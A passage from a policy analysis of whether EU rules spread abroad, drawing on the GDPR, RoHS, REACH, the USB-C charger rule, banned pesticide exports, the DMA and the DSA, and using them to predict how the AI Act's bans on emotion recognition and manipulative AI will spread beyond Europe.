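Cookie banners, which ask visitors to agree to tracking, also vary with location. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found that sites were more likely to show no banner when either the site or the visitor was outside the EU. When both were outside, it classed 13.5% of banners as probably compliant with the GDPR and 63% as probably non-compliant.

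Even some European companies treat visitors differently depending on where they are, although the GDPR covers all of them. The same study found that 27.6% of EU websites showed European visitors what it classed as a "full" banner, but only 20.9% showed one to Americans. Companies that offer foreigners less even when the law requires equal treatment are unlikely to extend European protections to them voluntarily.

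A snapshot like this shows that companies treat users differently by country, but it is weaker evidence of why. A site that shows its banner in every country may be following the GDPR everywhere, or it may be obeying privacy laws that other countries have passed since.

### Why some duties spread and others did not

Outside Europe, companies mostly did not adopt the GDPR duties that would have reduced their revenue. A website that asks for consent before tracking visitors earns less from advertising when they refuse, so asking Americans too would lose it more money. It already knows roughly where its visitors are, so it can cheaply limit the request to those in Europe.

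A company can also change its policy later, as Airbnb did. Its American privacy policy of April 2018 let any user ask it to erase their personal information. In January 2019 it limited full deletion to users "in certain jurisdictions". A company may start with a single policy because a deadline is close, then create a second once it learns what the first costs. Studies that stop a few months after a law takes effect can therefore overstate how far the law has spread.

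Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that firms were more likely to extend a GDPR requirement to Americans if it cost little to meet. For example, many American privacy policies came to include promises to tell users about security breaches or to give them copies of their data. Keeping these promises still cost something, and no American law required all of these firms to make them.

The GDPR's effects also spread through shared code. If a developer removes a tracking tool from a page that everyone loads, Americans benefit even if nobody decided to protect them. To keep the tool for Americans, the company has to add a rule that checks each visitor's location. Large websites can easily do this, but the owner of a small one may not bother. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites accounted for most of the overall reduction, although their estimate for popular sites outside the GDPR's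 scope was too imprecise to be conclusive.

Internal processes probably spread furthest, but the evidence for this is weaker because outsiders can't see them. The GDPR requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and keep records of how they use data. A company has little reason to keep these records only for Europeans. The legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski, whom Frankenreiter cites, expect companies to extend internal compliance more readily than individual rights. Internal compliance also helps foreign customers less, because a company can know exactly what data it holds about Americans and still sell it.

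The strongest predictor Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously, and that lawyers and compliance officers share what they know across the firm. Firms with European offices may also differ in size or type of customer, so the offices themselves may not be the cause. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that firms improved their American policies for fear of European penalties.

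### Privacy laws in other countries

Governments have adopted European-style privacy rules more widely than companies have applied them by choice. Greenleaf counted 172 countries with data privacy laws by March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*), and in October 2025 added the Gambia as the 173rd, subject to its president's assent. Other counts are lower, depending on which laws qualify. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted 144 countries, including only those with comprehensive laws (*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*).

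Most of these countries passed privacy laws for reasons other than the GDPR. The total includes the EU's own members and goes back to Sweden's law of 1973. Since 1973, an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first privacy law, and since 2020 the average has been 5.4. Over five years, the faster rate adds about ten countries, so even if the GDPR caused the whole increase, it had a modest effect on the number of countries with privacy laws.

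The GDPR probably had more influence on what the laws contain. Twelve countries passed their first privacy law in 2023 and 2024, but Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes that revisions to existing laws have become more important than new ones. A government that updates an old privacy law can use the GDPR as a model. That model may become weaker, since the European Commission has proposed significant changes to it, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*.

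The United States also had a domestic model in California's privacy act. By August 2019 more than half of the states had proposed broad privacy bills or set up task forces to consider them. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2019), in *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, compared the GDPR with California's act and described California as a rival candidate to set the new standard. In a later version, which Frankenreiter quotes, they conclude that the GDPR has influenced American companies but mostly not American legislatures.

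#### The part played by adequacy decisions

The EU can also reward governments that copy its privacy law by granting their countries adequacy decisions. Without one, companies need other safeguards, such as special contract terms, to send personal data there from the European Economic Area. A country whose companies process payrolls or answer calls for European clients therefore has an economic reason to strengthen its privacy law.

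The EU could block transfers of personal data to other countries long before the GDPR. *The EU-U.S. Privacy Collision* (Schwartz, 2013) argued that this authority had strengthened Europe's influence over privacy decisions elsewhere. But *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) questions the common picture of the EU as a "privacy cop" that imposes its rules through market power alone, and describes adequacy talks as collaborative.

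It is hard to say how much of the growth in privacy laws came from adequacy. The Commission has issued adequacy decisions for only a small minority of the countries with such laws. Others may have legislated hoping to get one, but their companies could already receive European data under contract terms, which made a decision less valuable. Adequacy probably explains changes in some important trading partners, such as Japan, better than it explains the worldwide growth.

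The AI Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so fewer governments will probably copy its bans than have copied European privacy law. But regulators could use those privacy laws against emotion recognition, as in the Budapest Bank case.

### What the precedent predicts for the bans

The closest parallel to the emotion recognition ban is Facebook's facial recognition, a single biometric feature of a single product. Facebook gave it different default settings in Europe and the United States, even after promising to treat everyone alike. Emotion scores are at least as easy to control by location, and they are worth more to a specialist vendor than facial recognition was to Facebook. The GDPR precedent therefore suggests that most specialist vendors will switch the scores off for employees in Europe and keep selling them elsewhere.

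A company like Microsoft is more likely to withdraw emotion recognition everywhere, because it earns more from business customers' trust than it would from scoring their employees' emotions. Multinational employers may also stop using it outside Europe, since having a European office was the best predictor of whether privacy protections spread. If so, an employer's European compliance department could do more to protect its American employees than the vendor does. The AI Act's larger fines might not increase this spread, because fear of European penalties does not seem to explain what firms promised Americans under the GDPR.

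The prediction for the manipulation bans depends on which part of the product manipulates people. Changing how a chatbot is trained is like removing a tracker from shared code, so the change would probably reach users everywhere. But a companion app may also keep people engaged through notifications, payment screens or the message it shows when someone tries to leave. A company can vary these features by country as easily as a cookie banner, and if they bring in money, it will probably change them only in Europe.

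Dating sites offer some hope that companion apps will extend European protections to users elsewhere, because people confide in both and may prefer a company that promises to treat them well. But customers can check a privacy promise more easily than a promise not to manipulate them. They can see whether their profile disappears after they ask a dating site to delete their data, but they may not notice that a chatbot they have grown attached to is manipulating them. The chatbot's company therefore has less to gain from stopping.

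## Evidence from chemicals and electronics

Companies can show a different web page to visitors in each place, but building the same phone to two standards takes different parts and sometimes different machinery. The cost argument should therefore be stronger for physical products than for websites. The EU's electronics rules changed what companies make for the rest of the world, but its bans on dangerous pesticides did not. European factories still make many of these pesticides for farmers elsewhere.

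### Lead, cadmium and a shared supply chain

The EU's Restriction of Hazardous Substances Directive (RoHS) has applied to electrical and electronic equipment since July 2006. It originally restricted lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two groups of flame retardants. In 2015 the EU added four phthalates, which soften plastic. A material may contain no more than 0.01% cadmium and 0.1% of each of the other substances (Compliance & Risks, *Global RoHS Comparison Table*, 2025).

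Lead is the clearest example of why manufacturers didn't keep a second version. They had attached components to circuit boards with tin-lead solder. Common lead-free solders melt at about 217°C instead of 183°C, so a factory that switches needs hotter ovens and components that can withstand them. It also has to keep traces of lead off the new line. To keep using lead for American customers, a company would have had to run two lines and stock two versions of many parts. Its suppliers often didn't know where the finished phones would go, so they had reason to make only the parts that every customer could use. In terms of the rule *D + R > L*, a second version cost a lot, and little foreign profit was at stake because customers didn't choose phones for the lead in them.

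Experts at the time expected companies to respond this way, though these were informed judgements rather than measurements. In *EU's e-waste rules affect global market* (2007), Selin and VanDeveer said that most international firms prefer to work to as few standards as possible and usually choose the strictest. The trade magazine Chemical Processing wrote that EU standards had already "become default global standards".

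*Impact of technological innovation and regulation development on e-waste toxicity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured the metals in 36 mobile phones made between 2002 and 2013, mostly by leading brands such as Nokia, Samsung and Apple. The lead content fell significantly in 2006, the year RoHS took effect. That fits a worldwide change, since these brands sold similar models in many countries, but the researchers don't report which market each phone was made for. The study can't show whether RoHS reduced cadmium, because none was found in any phone, even those from 2002. Two later models, a BlackBerry from 2011 and an iPhone 5 from 2012, released more lead than the limit in an American test for hazardous waste. They may still have been legal in Europe, because RoHS exempts some uses of lead that have no workable substitute.

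The main official estimate of RoHS's effect covers only Europe. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2023) cites a study finding that RoHS may have cut the restricted substances in equipment sold in the EU by about two thirds between 2003 and 2016. The Commission adds that other laws contributed and that the effect is hard to quantify. Estimates suggest that 23–28% of the products inspectors checked broke the rules, and compliance is unlikely to be better in countries without inspections.

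Manufacturers can run a second production line when customers have a strong enough reason to want its products. RoHS doesn't cover military or space equipment, and many makers of such equipment have kept using leaded solder because lead-free joints can grow tiny metal whiskers that cause short circuits. Ordinary phone buyers had no such reason to pay for phones made with leaded solder.

### Which governments followed

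Other governments acted quickly. Japan's rules began in the same month as Europe's, China's in March 2007 and South Korea's in January 2008, according to IDE-JETRO's *Impact of Product-related Environmental Regulations (PRERs) on Policies in Asia*. The Japanese research institute says governments adopted such laws to prepare their exporters for markets like Europe's by holding them to similar rules at home, and to keep out products that those markets would reject.

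Biedenkopf (2012), in *Hazardous Substances in Electronics*, concluded that the European directive both triggered and shaped the Chinese rules, although China's own growing problem with electronic waste also mattered. The Chinese rules differed from the directive largely because China's economy, administration and legal system had limited capacity to apply something similar. They moved closer to Europe's as officials learned from the EU's experience. This is some encouragement for those who worry about the loose copies of the AI Act's bans, since it shows that a weak first version can become stricter.

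Laws modelled on the EU directive still differ in what they restrict. The British Retail Consortium reports that China, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Ukraine now restrict the same ten substances as the EU, while Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia restrict only the original six. National Law Review's *Monitoring EU Electronics Supply Chain under RoHS (Restriction of Hazardous Substances Directive)* says California adopted RoHS "essentially wholesale", but this overstates how many products California's law covers, since it applies mainly to heavy metals in screens and lighting. The law is still tied unusually directly to Europe's, because it bars the sale of certain devices if the EU directive would bar them for their heavy metals. The same article counts eight American states with similar statutes, though some require only disclosure. New laws are still appearing, and Compliance &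 Risks lists one in Bangladesh with a date of 10 June 2026.

These laws make de facto spread harder to measure, because a manufacturer that keeps lead out of phones sold in China today is obeying Chinese law. Voluntary spread is visible only in places with no such law, where people mostly get lead-free phones anyway.

### REACH and the reuse of safety data

REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, came into force in 2007. RoHS Guide's *REACH Regulations Worldwide* explains that companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and that the law restricts the most dangerous substances or requires authorisation for them. To register a substance, a company must supply data on its hazards.

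Such data are easy to reuse, because a toxicity test costs the same however many governments see the results. South Korea passed its own version of the law, known as K-REACH, in 2013, and companies that had registered a substance in Europe could submit much of the same data there. This made the Korean law cheaper to obey, even though reusing the data wasn't always free. Companies often share the cost of tests for REACH, and one that wants to use the results in another country may need the other owners' permission and have to pay them.

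Information spreads most easily in this way, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop selling a chemical. A company that has told European regulators how toxic a solvent is can go on selling it wherever the law allows. Similarly, a chatbot company could show a regulator in Seoul the results of its European manipulation tests at almost no cost, and leave the Korean version of the chatbot unchanged.

The US government and chemical industry lobbied against REACH while the EU was drafting it, arguing that it would be expensive and would obstruct trade. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, American companies could generally sell a chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency had grounds to stop them, whereas REACH makes companies supply data first. Congress strengthened the American law in 2016, and the agency must now assess each new chemical before it goes on sale, but companies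 still don't have to submit a standard set of data for every chemical. American exporters had to comply with REACH to keep their European customers, but that wasn't enough to make Congress adopt similar rules.

The European model may not get much stricter either. In March 2026, the Commission was preparing to abandon a six-year effort to overhaul REACH through the normal legislative route. *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* (Weizman, 2026) describes this as a potential win for the chemicals lobby.

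### What Apple did about the common charger

Since 28 December 2024, new phones, tablets and many other small devices have needed a USB-C charging port to be sold in the EU. The rule has also applied to laptops since April 2026. Apple had objected that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation. But in September 2023, more than a year before the first deadline, it replaced its own Lightning port with USB-C on iPhone 15 models sold worldwide.

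The iPhone's switch to USB-C is a good example of de facto spread, because American law didn't require it and a separate American iPhone would have needed different parts and accessories. Apple had already moved its laptops and most of its iPads to USB-C, so it might have changed the iPhone eventually. But the timing, and an Apple executive's public remark in 2022 that the company would have to comply, suggest that the EU rule at least brought the change forward.

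Apple did not apply the rule to everything it sold. When the deadline came, it stopped selling the iPhone 14 and iPhone SE, which had Lightning ports, in the EU but kept selling them in the United States until February 2025. EU law also gives buyers the option of a device without a charger. In October 2025 Apple launched a MacBook Pro that came without a charger in Europe and with one in the United States. Apple kept a single design where a second would have complicated manufacturing, but varied things that were easy to change, such as which old models it sold and whether it included a charger.

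### Pesticides that Europe bans and still makes

The EU banned the weedkiller glufosinate in 2018 after finding that it damages fertility. It is now one of the EU's most exported banned pesticides. In 2024 companies gave notice of exports of almost 122,000 tonnes of banned pesticides, up from about 81,000 tonnes in 2018, according to *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*, an investigation by Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, and Unearthed, a journalism project funded by Greenpeace UK. The 2024 figure was still in use when Euronews' *EU exports of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (2026) appeared on 4 December.

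The exports were bound for 93 countries, three quarters of them low- or middle-income. But the largest importer was the United States, followed by Brazil with nearly 15,000 tonnes. African countries accounted for nearly 9,000 tonnes. The German company BASF gave notice of more than 33,000 tonnes.

Unearthed (2025) explains that companies estimate these amounts before the year's first shipment, and that most of the weights are for mixtures containing a banned chemical. The increase since 2018 is mainly a result of Europe's own bans, because when the EU bans another pesticide, any continuing exports of it are added to the total. The number of banned pesticides for export rose from 41 to 75 over the period. The figures are therefore good evidence that production continued after the bans, but weak evidence that it grew.

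In October 2020 the Commission promised to stop companies making banned chemicals for export, with legislation due by 2023. It never proposed any, and in June 2026 it dropped the plan. In a statement reproduced in PAN Europe's *European Commission backtracks on promise to end EU exports*, it argues that importing countries might buy "the same or worse chemical pesticides" from companies elsewhere, so a ban would only penalise European industry. Campaigners reply that this is the industry's own argument. The Commission prefers to work through international conventions and the existing rules on notice and consent, under which importing countries can refuse some chemicals. It has not published the impact assessment it began in 2023, according to foodwatch's *EU Commission abandons ban on exports of non-approved pesticides* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether its analysis supports the decision.

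Some national governments have gone further. France's restrictions on these exports took effect in 2022, and Syngenta moved some of its activities from there to Germany. Germany's exports rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to more than 50,000 in 2024, though glufosinate accounts for much of that rise. Syngenta's move gives the Commission's argument some support but doesn't settle the matter, because moving production within the EU is easier than moving it out.

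Belgium adopted an export ban in 2023, and two industry associations asked the Council of State to annul it, arguing among other things that the federal government had no power to ban exports. The Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 44/2026* (2026) found in April that the government has this power in principle, and left the Council of State to decide whether this particular ban is lawful.

### Why one ban changed world production

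Shared production explains only part of the difference. Syngenta told Public Eye that it makes its compounds in "only a few places around the world", so pesticide production is concentrated too. But a pesticide is a separate product, so when Europe bans it, the factory loses its European orders and can keep making it for other markets. Lead was an ingredient in products that Europeans still wanted to buy, so manufacturers had to redesign those products to keep selling them in Europe. They then had a compliant version to sell everywhere.

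Demand abroad probably mattered more. A Brazilian soybean farmer buys a fungicide banned in the EU because it kills fungus, and will look for another supplier if Syngenta or BASF stops selling it. Poor regulation in importing countries can't be the whole explanation, because California wrote Europe's limits on heavy metals in electronics into its own law yet permits pesticides that the EU has banned, according to *California Permits Pesticides the EU Has Banned* (Binot, 2026). Californian growers may lose part of a crop without a pesticide, whereas removing lead from a television makes almost no difference that viewers care about.

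Visibility worked in the same direction, because most people can't tell whether their phone contains lead and so didn't miss it, while farmers know exactly which pesticide they are buying. The people with most reason to object to a pesticide are farm workers and those who eat the food, but they don't choose the product and may not know what the farmer sprayed.

Europe can still influence foreign farmers through the food it imports. It already bars food containing residues of two insecticides that harm bees, and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has ruled that the government may suspend imports with residues of certain other banned pesticides (*The government could ban the import of fruit and vegetables*). In September 2026 EU governments backed near-zero limits for residues of hazardous pesticides, but they still had to agree the law with Parliament (The Brussels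 Times, *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers*, 2026). Such rules affect only growers who sell to Europe, much as the AI Act reaches foreign companies whose output is used in the EU.

### Which of the two the AI bans resemble

| | Lead in electronics | Banned pesticides | Emotion scores for employees | Manipulative chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What a company does to comply in Europe** | Redesigns the product | Stops selling it | Switches off a feature | Retrains the model or changes the app |
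| **Cost of keeping the old version elsewhere** | High | Low | Low | High for training, low for features such as notifications |
| **Who abroad wants what Europe bans** | Almost nobody | Farmers | Some employers | Some companies, but few users |
| **Who can see it** | Almost nobody | The farmer | The employer, but not always the employee | Often nobody outside the company |

The ban on emotion recognition resembles the pesticide bans. Employers want emotion scores just as farmers want fungicide, and the employees whose voices the software analyses have as little say as farm workers. The AI Act also has no export ban. The pesticide case suggests that European vendors will keep selling the scores abroad and that campaigners will find it hard to stop them, since campaigners have struggled for years to stop exports even of pesticides that can poison people.

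In one respect, the emotion recognition ban is even less likely to spread than the pesticide bans. Banned pesticides can come back to Europe in food, which gives Europeans a selfish reason to care how farmers use them elsewhere. A call centre in Ohio that scores its agents' emotions from their voices has no similar effect on Europeans.

The comparison is imperfect because vendors are still allowed to sell emotion recognition in Europe for use on customers, and could sell only that version everywhere. Belgium's export ban addresses a similar situation by allowing exports of some chemicals that EU law bans only in part, solely for the uses that remain legal in Europe. A government could write a similar rule for emotion recognition, letting vendors export it for use on customers but not on employees. The rule would be difficult to enforce because the exported software would be the same in both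 cases.

The bans on manipulative AI resemble RoHS when the manipulation is an unwanted by-product of training, because users outside Europe are no more likely to miss it than they were to miss lead in electronics. A companion app that makes money from dependent users is closer to the pesticide case, although the person harmed is also the customer and can stop paying.

RoHS is also too optimistic a precedent because software can be easier than electronics to change for a single market. A chatbot company may be able to comply in Europe just by filtering a finished model's answers, whereas a phone maker can't remove the lead from a circuit board by changing a setting. Even the Apple case is less encouraging than it looks, because most features of an app can be varied by region, like the charger in the box, rather than being built into the product like the phone's port.

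The other difference is that lead is easier to measure than manipulation. RoHS spread down the supply chain partly because a phone maker could ask a supplier to certify that its parts contained less than 0.1% lead, and a laboratory could check. No test gives a comparable figure for manipulation, which depends on who is talking to the chatbot and what harm is likely to follow. A company that builds a companion app on another developer's model can't rely on buying a manipulation-free model, and it can introduce manipulation through the instructions it gives the model.

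## Evidence from platform regulation

The EU's two recent laws on online platforms are the closest precedent in technology for the AI bans, because they too apply mainly to software. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to open digital markets to competition by placing duties on certain services of a few very large companies, called gatekeepers. Most of those duties began in March 2024. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services moderate content, show advertisements and design their interfaces. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

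### What the gatekeepers changed only in Europe

The gatekeepers confined most of what they did under the DMA to European users:

- **Apple** let iPhone owners install app stores run by other companies, pick a browser from a list, and use browsers built on engines other than Apple's own.
- **Google** began asking people before it combined their data from services such as Search and YouTube. It also offered a choice of search engine on Android phones and removed some links from its search results to its own maps and flight listings.
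- **Meta** let people separate their Instagram and Facebook accounts, so that it no longer combined data from the two, and use Messenger without a Facebook account.

Apple's method shows how precisely a company can sort its customers by region. An iPhone checks where its owner's account is registered and where the phone is before it offers another company's app store. A European who stays abroad too long loses some of the functions of such stores.

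Extending these changes beyond Europe would be expensive because they let competitors take business from the companies that make them. Apple charges many developers up to 30% on sales through its own store, so opening the iPhone to other stores worldwide could cost it far more than maintaining a European version. In the rule *D + R > L*, the foreign profit at stake (*L*) is very large.

Apple kept other app stores off iPhones in Japan for the 21 months in which only European law required it to allow them. It allowed them in Japan only in December 2025, when a Japanese law with similar aims took full effect.

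Access to contactless payments spread further, without a foreign law requiring it. In July 2024 Apple settled a separate EU competition case by giving other companies' payment apps free access to the iPhone's contactless chip in Europe. A month later it announced access for developers in the United States, Japan and several other countries, but charged them fees. Once Apple had built the technology, it was willing to share it abroad but not to give up the income.

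### Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI

Companies can also respond to a European rule by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States, and OpenAI delayed a voice feature in the EU. Apple held back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from European iPhones until April 2025. In June 2026 it announced that Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, would not launch on iPhones and iPads in the EU. This time it gave no date for an EU launch, as Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

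The DMA requires Apple to let rival assistants work with the iPhone on equal terms with its own. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argues that, under the regulators' "extreme interpretation", any assistant could read messages, make purchases and control other apps without essential protections. Apple says it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rivals use the same features safely. It offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing this intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

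The Commission disputed this the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops the company from introducing new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a way to comply, and that during that time no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared granting the exemption to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit.

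Apple and the Commission both describe an 18-month plan that the Commission rejected. The DMA doesn't forbid Siri AI, as the Commission says, but Apple is right that it could not launch the product as planned and comply from the first day. They disagree about whether Apple could have safely opened the iPhone to rivals sooner, which outsiders can't easily judge.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). By October the expected launch on European iPhones had moved to 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026). In early November, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) described the outlook as "optimistic".

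mobiFlip also calls Apple's legal explanation a pretext and suspects that the product wasn't ready, since many languages were missing from the test version. But Apple did offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset, and Aymeric reports that it already answered in French on Macs sold in Europe. The DMA's gatekeeper duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not those of the Mac or the headset. Someone in Lyon could therefore use the assistant on a laptop but not on the phone beside it. Missing languages cannot explain that difference for French speakers, whereas the DMA can.

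Apple may also have wanted to put pressure on Brussels. Bloomberg reported that the company knowingly used the missing feature for this purpose. If so, a company can benefit from offering an inferior version in Europe, because disappointed customers may complain to their governments. A vendor of workplace emotion recognition could hardly use this tactic, since few employees would complain that their voices were not being scored.

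The case shows that even a company with a strong global brand will sell different versions of its most important product when complying with a European rule is costly enough. It is weaker evidence about the AI bans, because the DMA required Apple to build something for its competitors, whereas the emotion ban requires a vendor to leave out a feature, which is usually cheaper.

### Which DSA duties companies kept in Europe

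The DSA requires smaller changes to companies' business models than the DMA does, so its duties had a better chance of spreading. Just after the DSA came fully into force, the legal scholars Martin Husovec and Jennifer Urban expected most of the law to have a modest effect abroad and some content moderation rules to have a larger one (*Will the DSA have the Brussels Effect?*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). Pershan, Madung and Shilongo (2024), writing shortly before them, also thought many of the law's effects were unlikely to spread beyond Europe.

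The largest platforms must offer Europeans a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. Husovec and Urban found that companies seemed to have offered this choice only in the EU, which weakens the argument that recommender systems are too interconnected to divide by region. However, switching off personalisation for some users is simpler than training a second personalised system, so the example doesn't show that a company could cheaply keep a manipulative recommender for the rest of the world.

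The DSA's appeal rights were also unlikely to spread in full. Many platforms already let users everywhere challenge the removal of a post, but the DSA lets Europeans challenge any restriction on a post's visibility, which is unusual and expensive for platforms to offer. Europeans can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. A platform could not offer that in a country with no such bodies.

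The Verfassungsblog article adds a political reason for companies not to adopt the DSA's rules voluntarily in other countries. If the main platforms did so, a legislature there could more easily make the rules compulsory, and the companies could then no longer withdraw the protections. This is the opposite of the idea that companies which already comply will lobby for an EU-style law.

#### Advertising to minors and transparency reports

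Limits on advertising to minors did reach users outside Europe, but the DSA is not the obvious cause. In the summer of 2021, Google and Facebook announced worldwide limits on how advertisers could target people under 18. The DSA was then a draft that did not ban profiling minors for advertising, and Britain's code on children's data was about to take effect. When the DSA's ban on such profiling arrived in 2023, the further changes were mostly limited to Europe. TikTok stopped showing personalised advertisements to 13- to 17-year-olds there, and Meta paused all advertising to minors in the region.

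Transparency reports have a similar history. Google published reports on its removals before the DSA required them, and the law's reporting duties concern decisions that affect users in the EU. Husovec and Urban thought the DSA might encourage companies to publish more detailed reports outside the EU, but a company that reveals more than its rivals also invites more scrutiny.

### TikTok's worldwide content rules

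The clearest evidence that the DSA changed a service outside Europe comes from its opponents. The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed internal company documents and published extracts in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). In 2023 TikTok began editing its Community Guidelines, which apply worldwide, to comply with the DSA. In a March 2024 summary, the company described the updates as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The updates included rules on coded statements that "normalize inequitable treatment" and on media presented out of context.

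This is better evidence of cause than matching dates or similar wording, because the company recorded its reason privately. But the committee wanted to show that Europe censors Americans, and its staff chose the extracts. It also added the word "global" to a quotation of Commission advice about reviewing "[global] community guidelines". The DSA also requires platforms to explain their rules clearly, so some of the edits may have clarified old rules instead of adding new ones.

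The committee's Democrats had answered an earlier Republican report in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, pointing out that the law forces no company to change its worldwide policy and that a platform can apply a decision in Finland without affecting users in the United States. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU's Digital Services Act* likewise explains that the DSA does not currently require platforms to suppress speech outside the EU. Both points are consistent with TikTok's documents, and they mean that the worldwide changes count as de facto spread.

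The Republican report overstates the difficulty of applying different content rules in each country. It says the rules "effectively must be" global because country-specific rules would force platforms to track users' locations, would fail against software that disguises those locations, and would cost too much. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to a public EU database over four months. The platforms applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU and its closest neighbours, but the remaining 1% is still more than four million decisions, and TikTok, YouTube and X reported some decisions limited to particular countries.

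#### What the moderation records can measure

Platforms must file a statement of reasons in the same database each time they remove or restrict content, but they have to list only the EU countries affected. The database is therefore poorly suited to comparing European and non-European versions of a service. Papaevangelou and Votta's 99% measures uniformity within Europe and doesn't show whether an American could still see the restricted content.

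ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the Digital Services Act, met the same obstacle in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), which analysed 57.4 million platform decisions from a single day, 31 July 2024. Platforms disabled content more often than they removed it. ITIF considered this a promising sign that they were not applying European rules worldwide, because they can disable a post in selected countries. But they removed "illegal or harmful speech" in more than 98% of cases. ITIF could not tell how many of those posts broke European law and how many broke only the platform's own rules. For nearly 90% of all decisions, platforms gave a reason so vague that ITIF left those decisions out of its analysis of causes.

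ITIF recommends that platforms state whether they also applied each decision outside the EU. Until they do, researchers have no measure of the DSA's effect outside the EU comparable to the tracker counts used for the GDPR.

### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 25 of the DSA is the existing rule most similar to the manipulation bans. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Lawyers and designers call such interfaces "dark patterns". The article doesn't require significant harm, so a breach should be easier to prove than a breach of the manipulation bans. But it applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that EU consumer or privacy law already covers.

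The Commission's first fine under the DSA was partly for a breach of this article. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, as AP's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of this to the blue checkmark. The checkmark once showed that the company had verified an account, but users can now buy it. The Commission found that the checkmark deceives people and exposes them to scams such as impersonation, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026).

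X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It could comply by changing only what users in Europe see. If X also changed the checkmark for American users, that would be good evidence that European rules spread, because X earns subscription income from the current checkmark and so has a reason to keep it.

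Two other companies agreed to change designs of this kind, and both agreements were limited to Europe. TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok's app launched in France and Spain, rewarded people for watching videos. After the Commission raised concerns about addiction, TikTok made a binding commitment in August 2024 to withdraw the rewards from the EU. The shopping platform Temu faced complaints from European consumer authorities about fake discounts, false deadlines and a "fortune wheel" that shoppers had to spin. It has agreed to change its commercial practices in the EU, according to Euronews' *Temu agrees to change commercial practices in EU, says Commission* (2026).

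#### Addictive design

The largest design cases rest on a different part of the DSA, which requires the biggest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a decision. TikTok called the finding against it "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*,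 2026).

The Commission thinks TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service, for example by switching off infinite scroll after a while and introducing effective screen breaks, including at night (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A company could limit either change to Europe as easily as Apple limits app stores. Both changes would reduce the time people spend watching and so the number of advertisements they see. If TikTok adopted them worldwide without a law requiring it, that would be strong evidence that companies will apply the manipulation bans everywhere.

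#### Vague duties

In *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, Schramm (2025) doubts that rules of this kind can spread at all. The DSA contains only a few precise standards. Much of the rest is broad aims, such as fairness and proportionality, which companies have to interpret themselves. Schramm expects them to do so in their own interest. The practices that spread worldwide may then be the companies' own, with the added prestige of European supervision.

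This conflicts with Siegmann and Anderljung's suggestion that a vague ban on manipulation could spread further because a cautious company would change its underlying design. Either outcome is possible, depending on how much a company fears a fine and how much it earns from the practice. TikTok edited its worldwide rules to comply with a broad law when stricter moderation probably cost it little, but it contests the findings on addictive design, where its advertising income is at stake.

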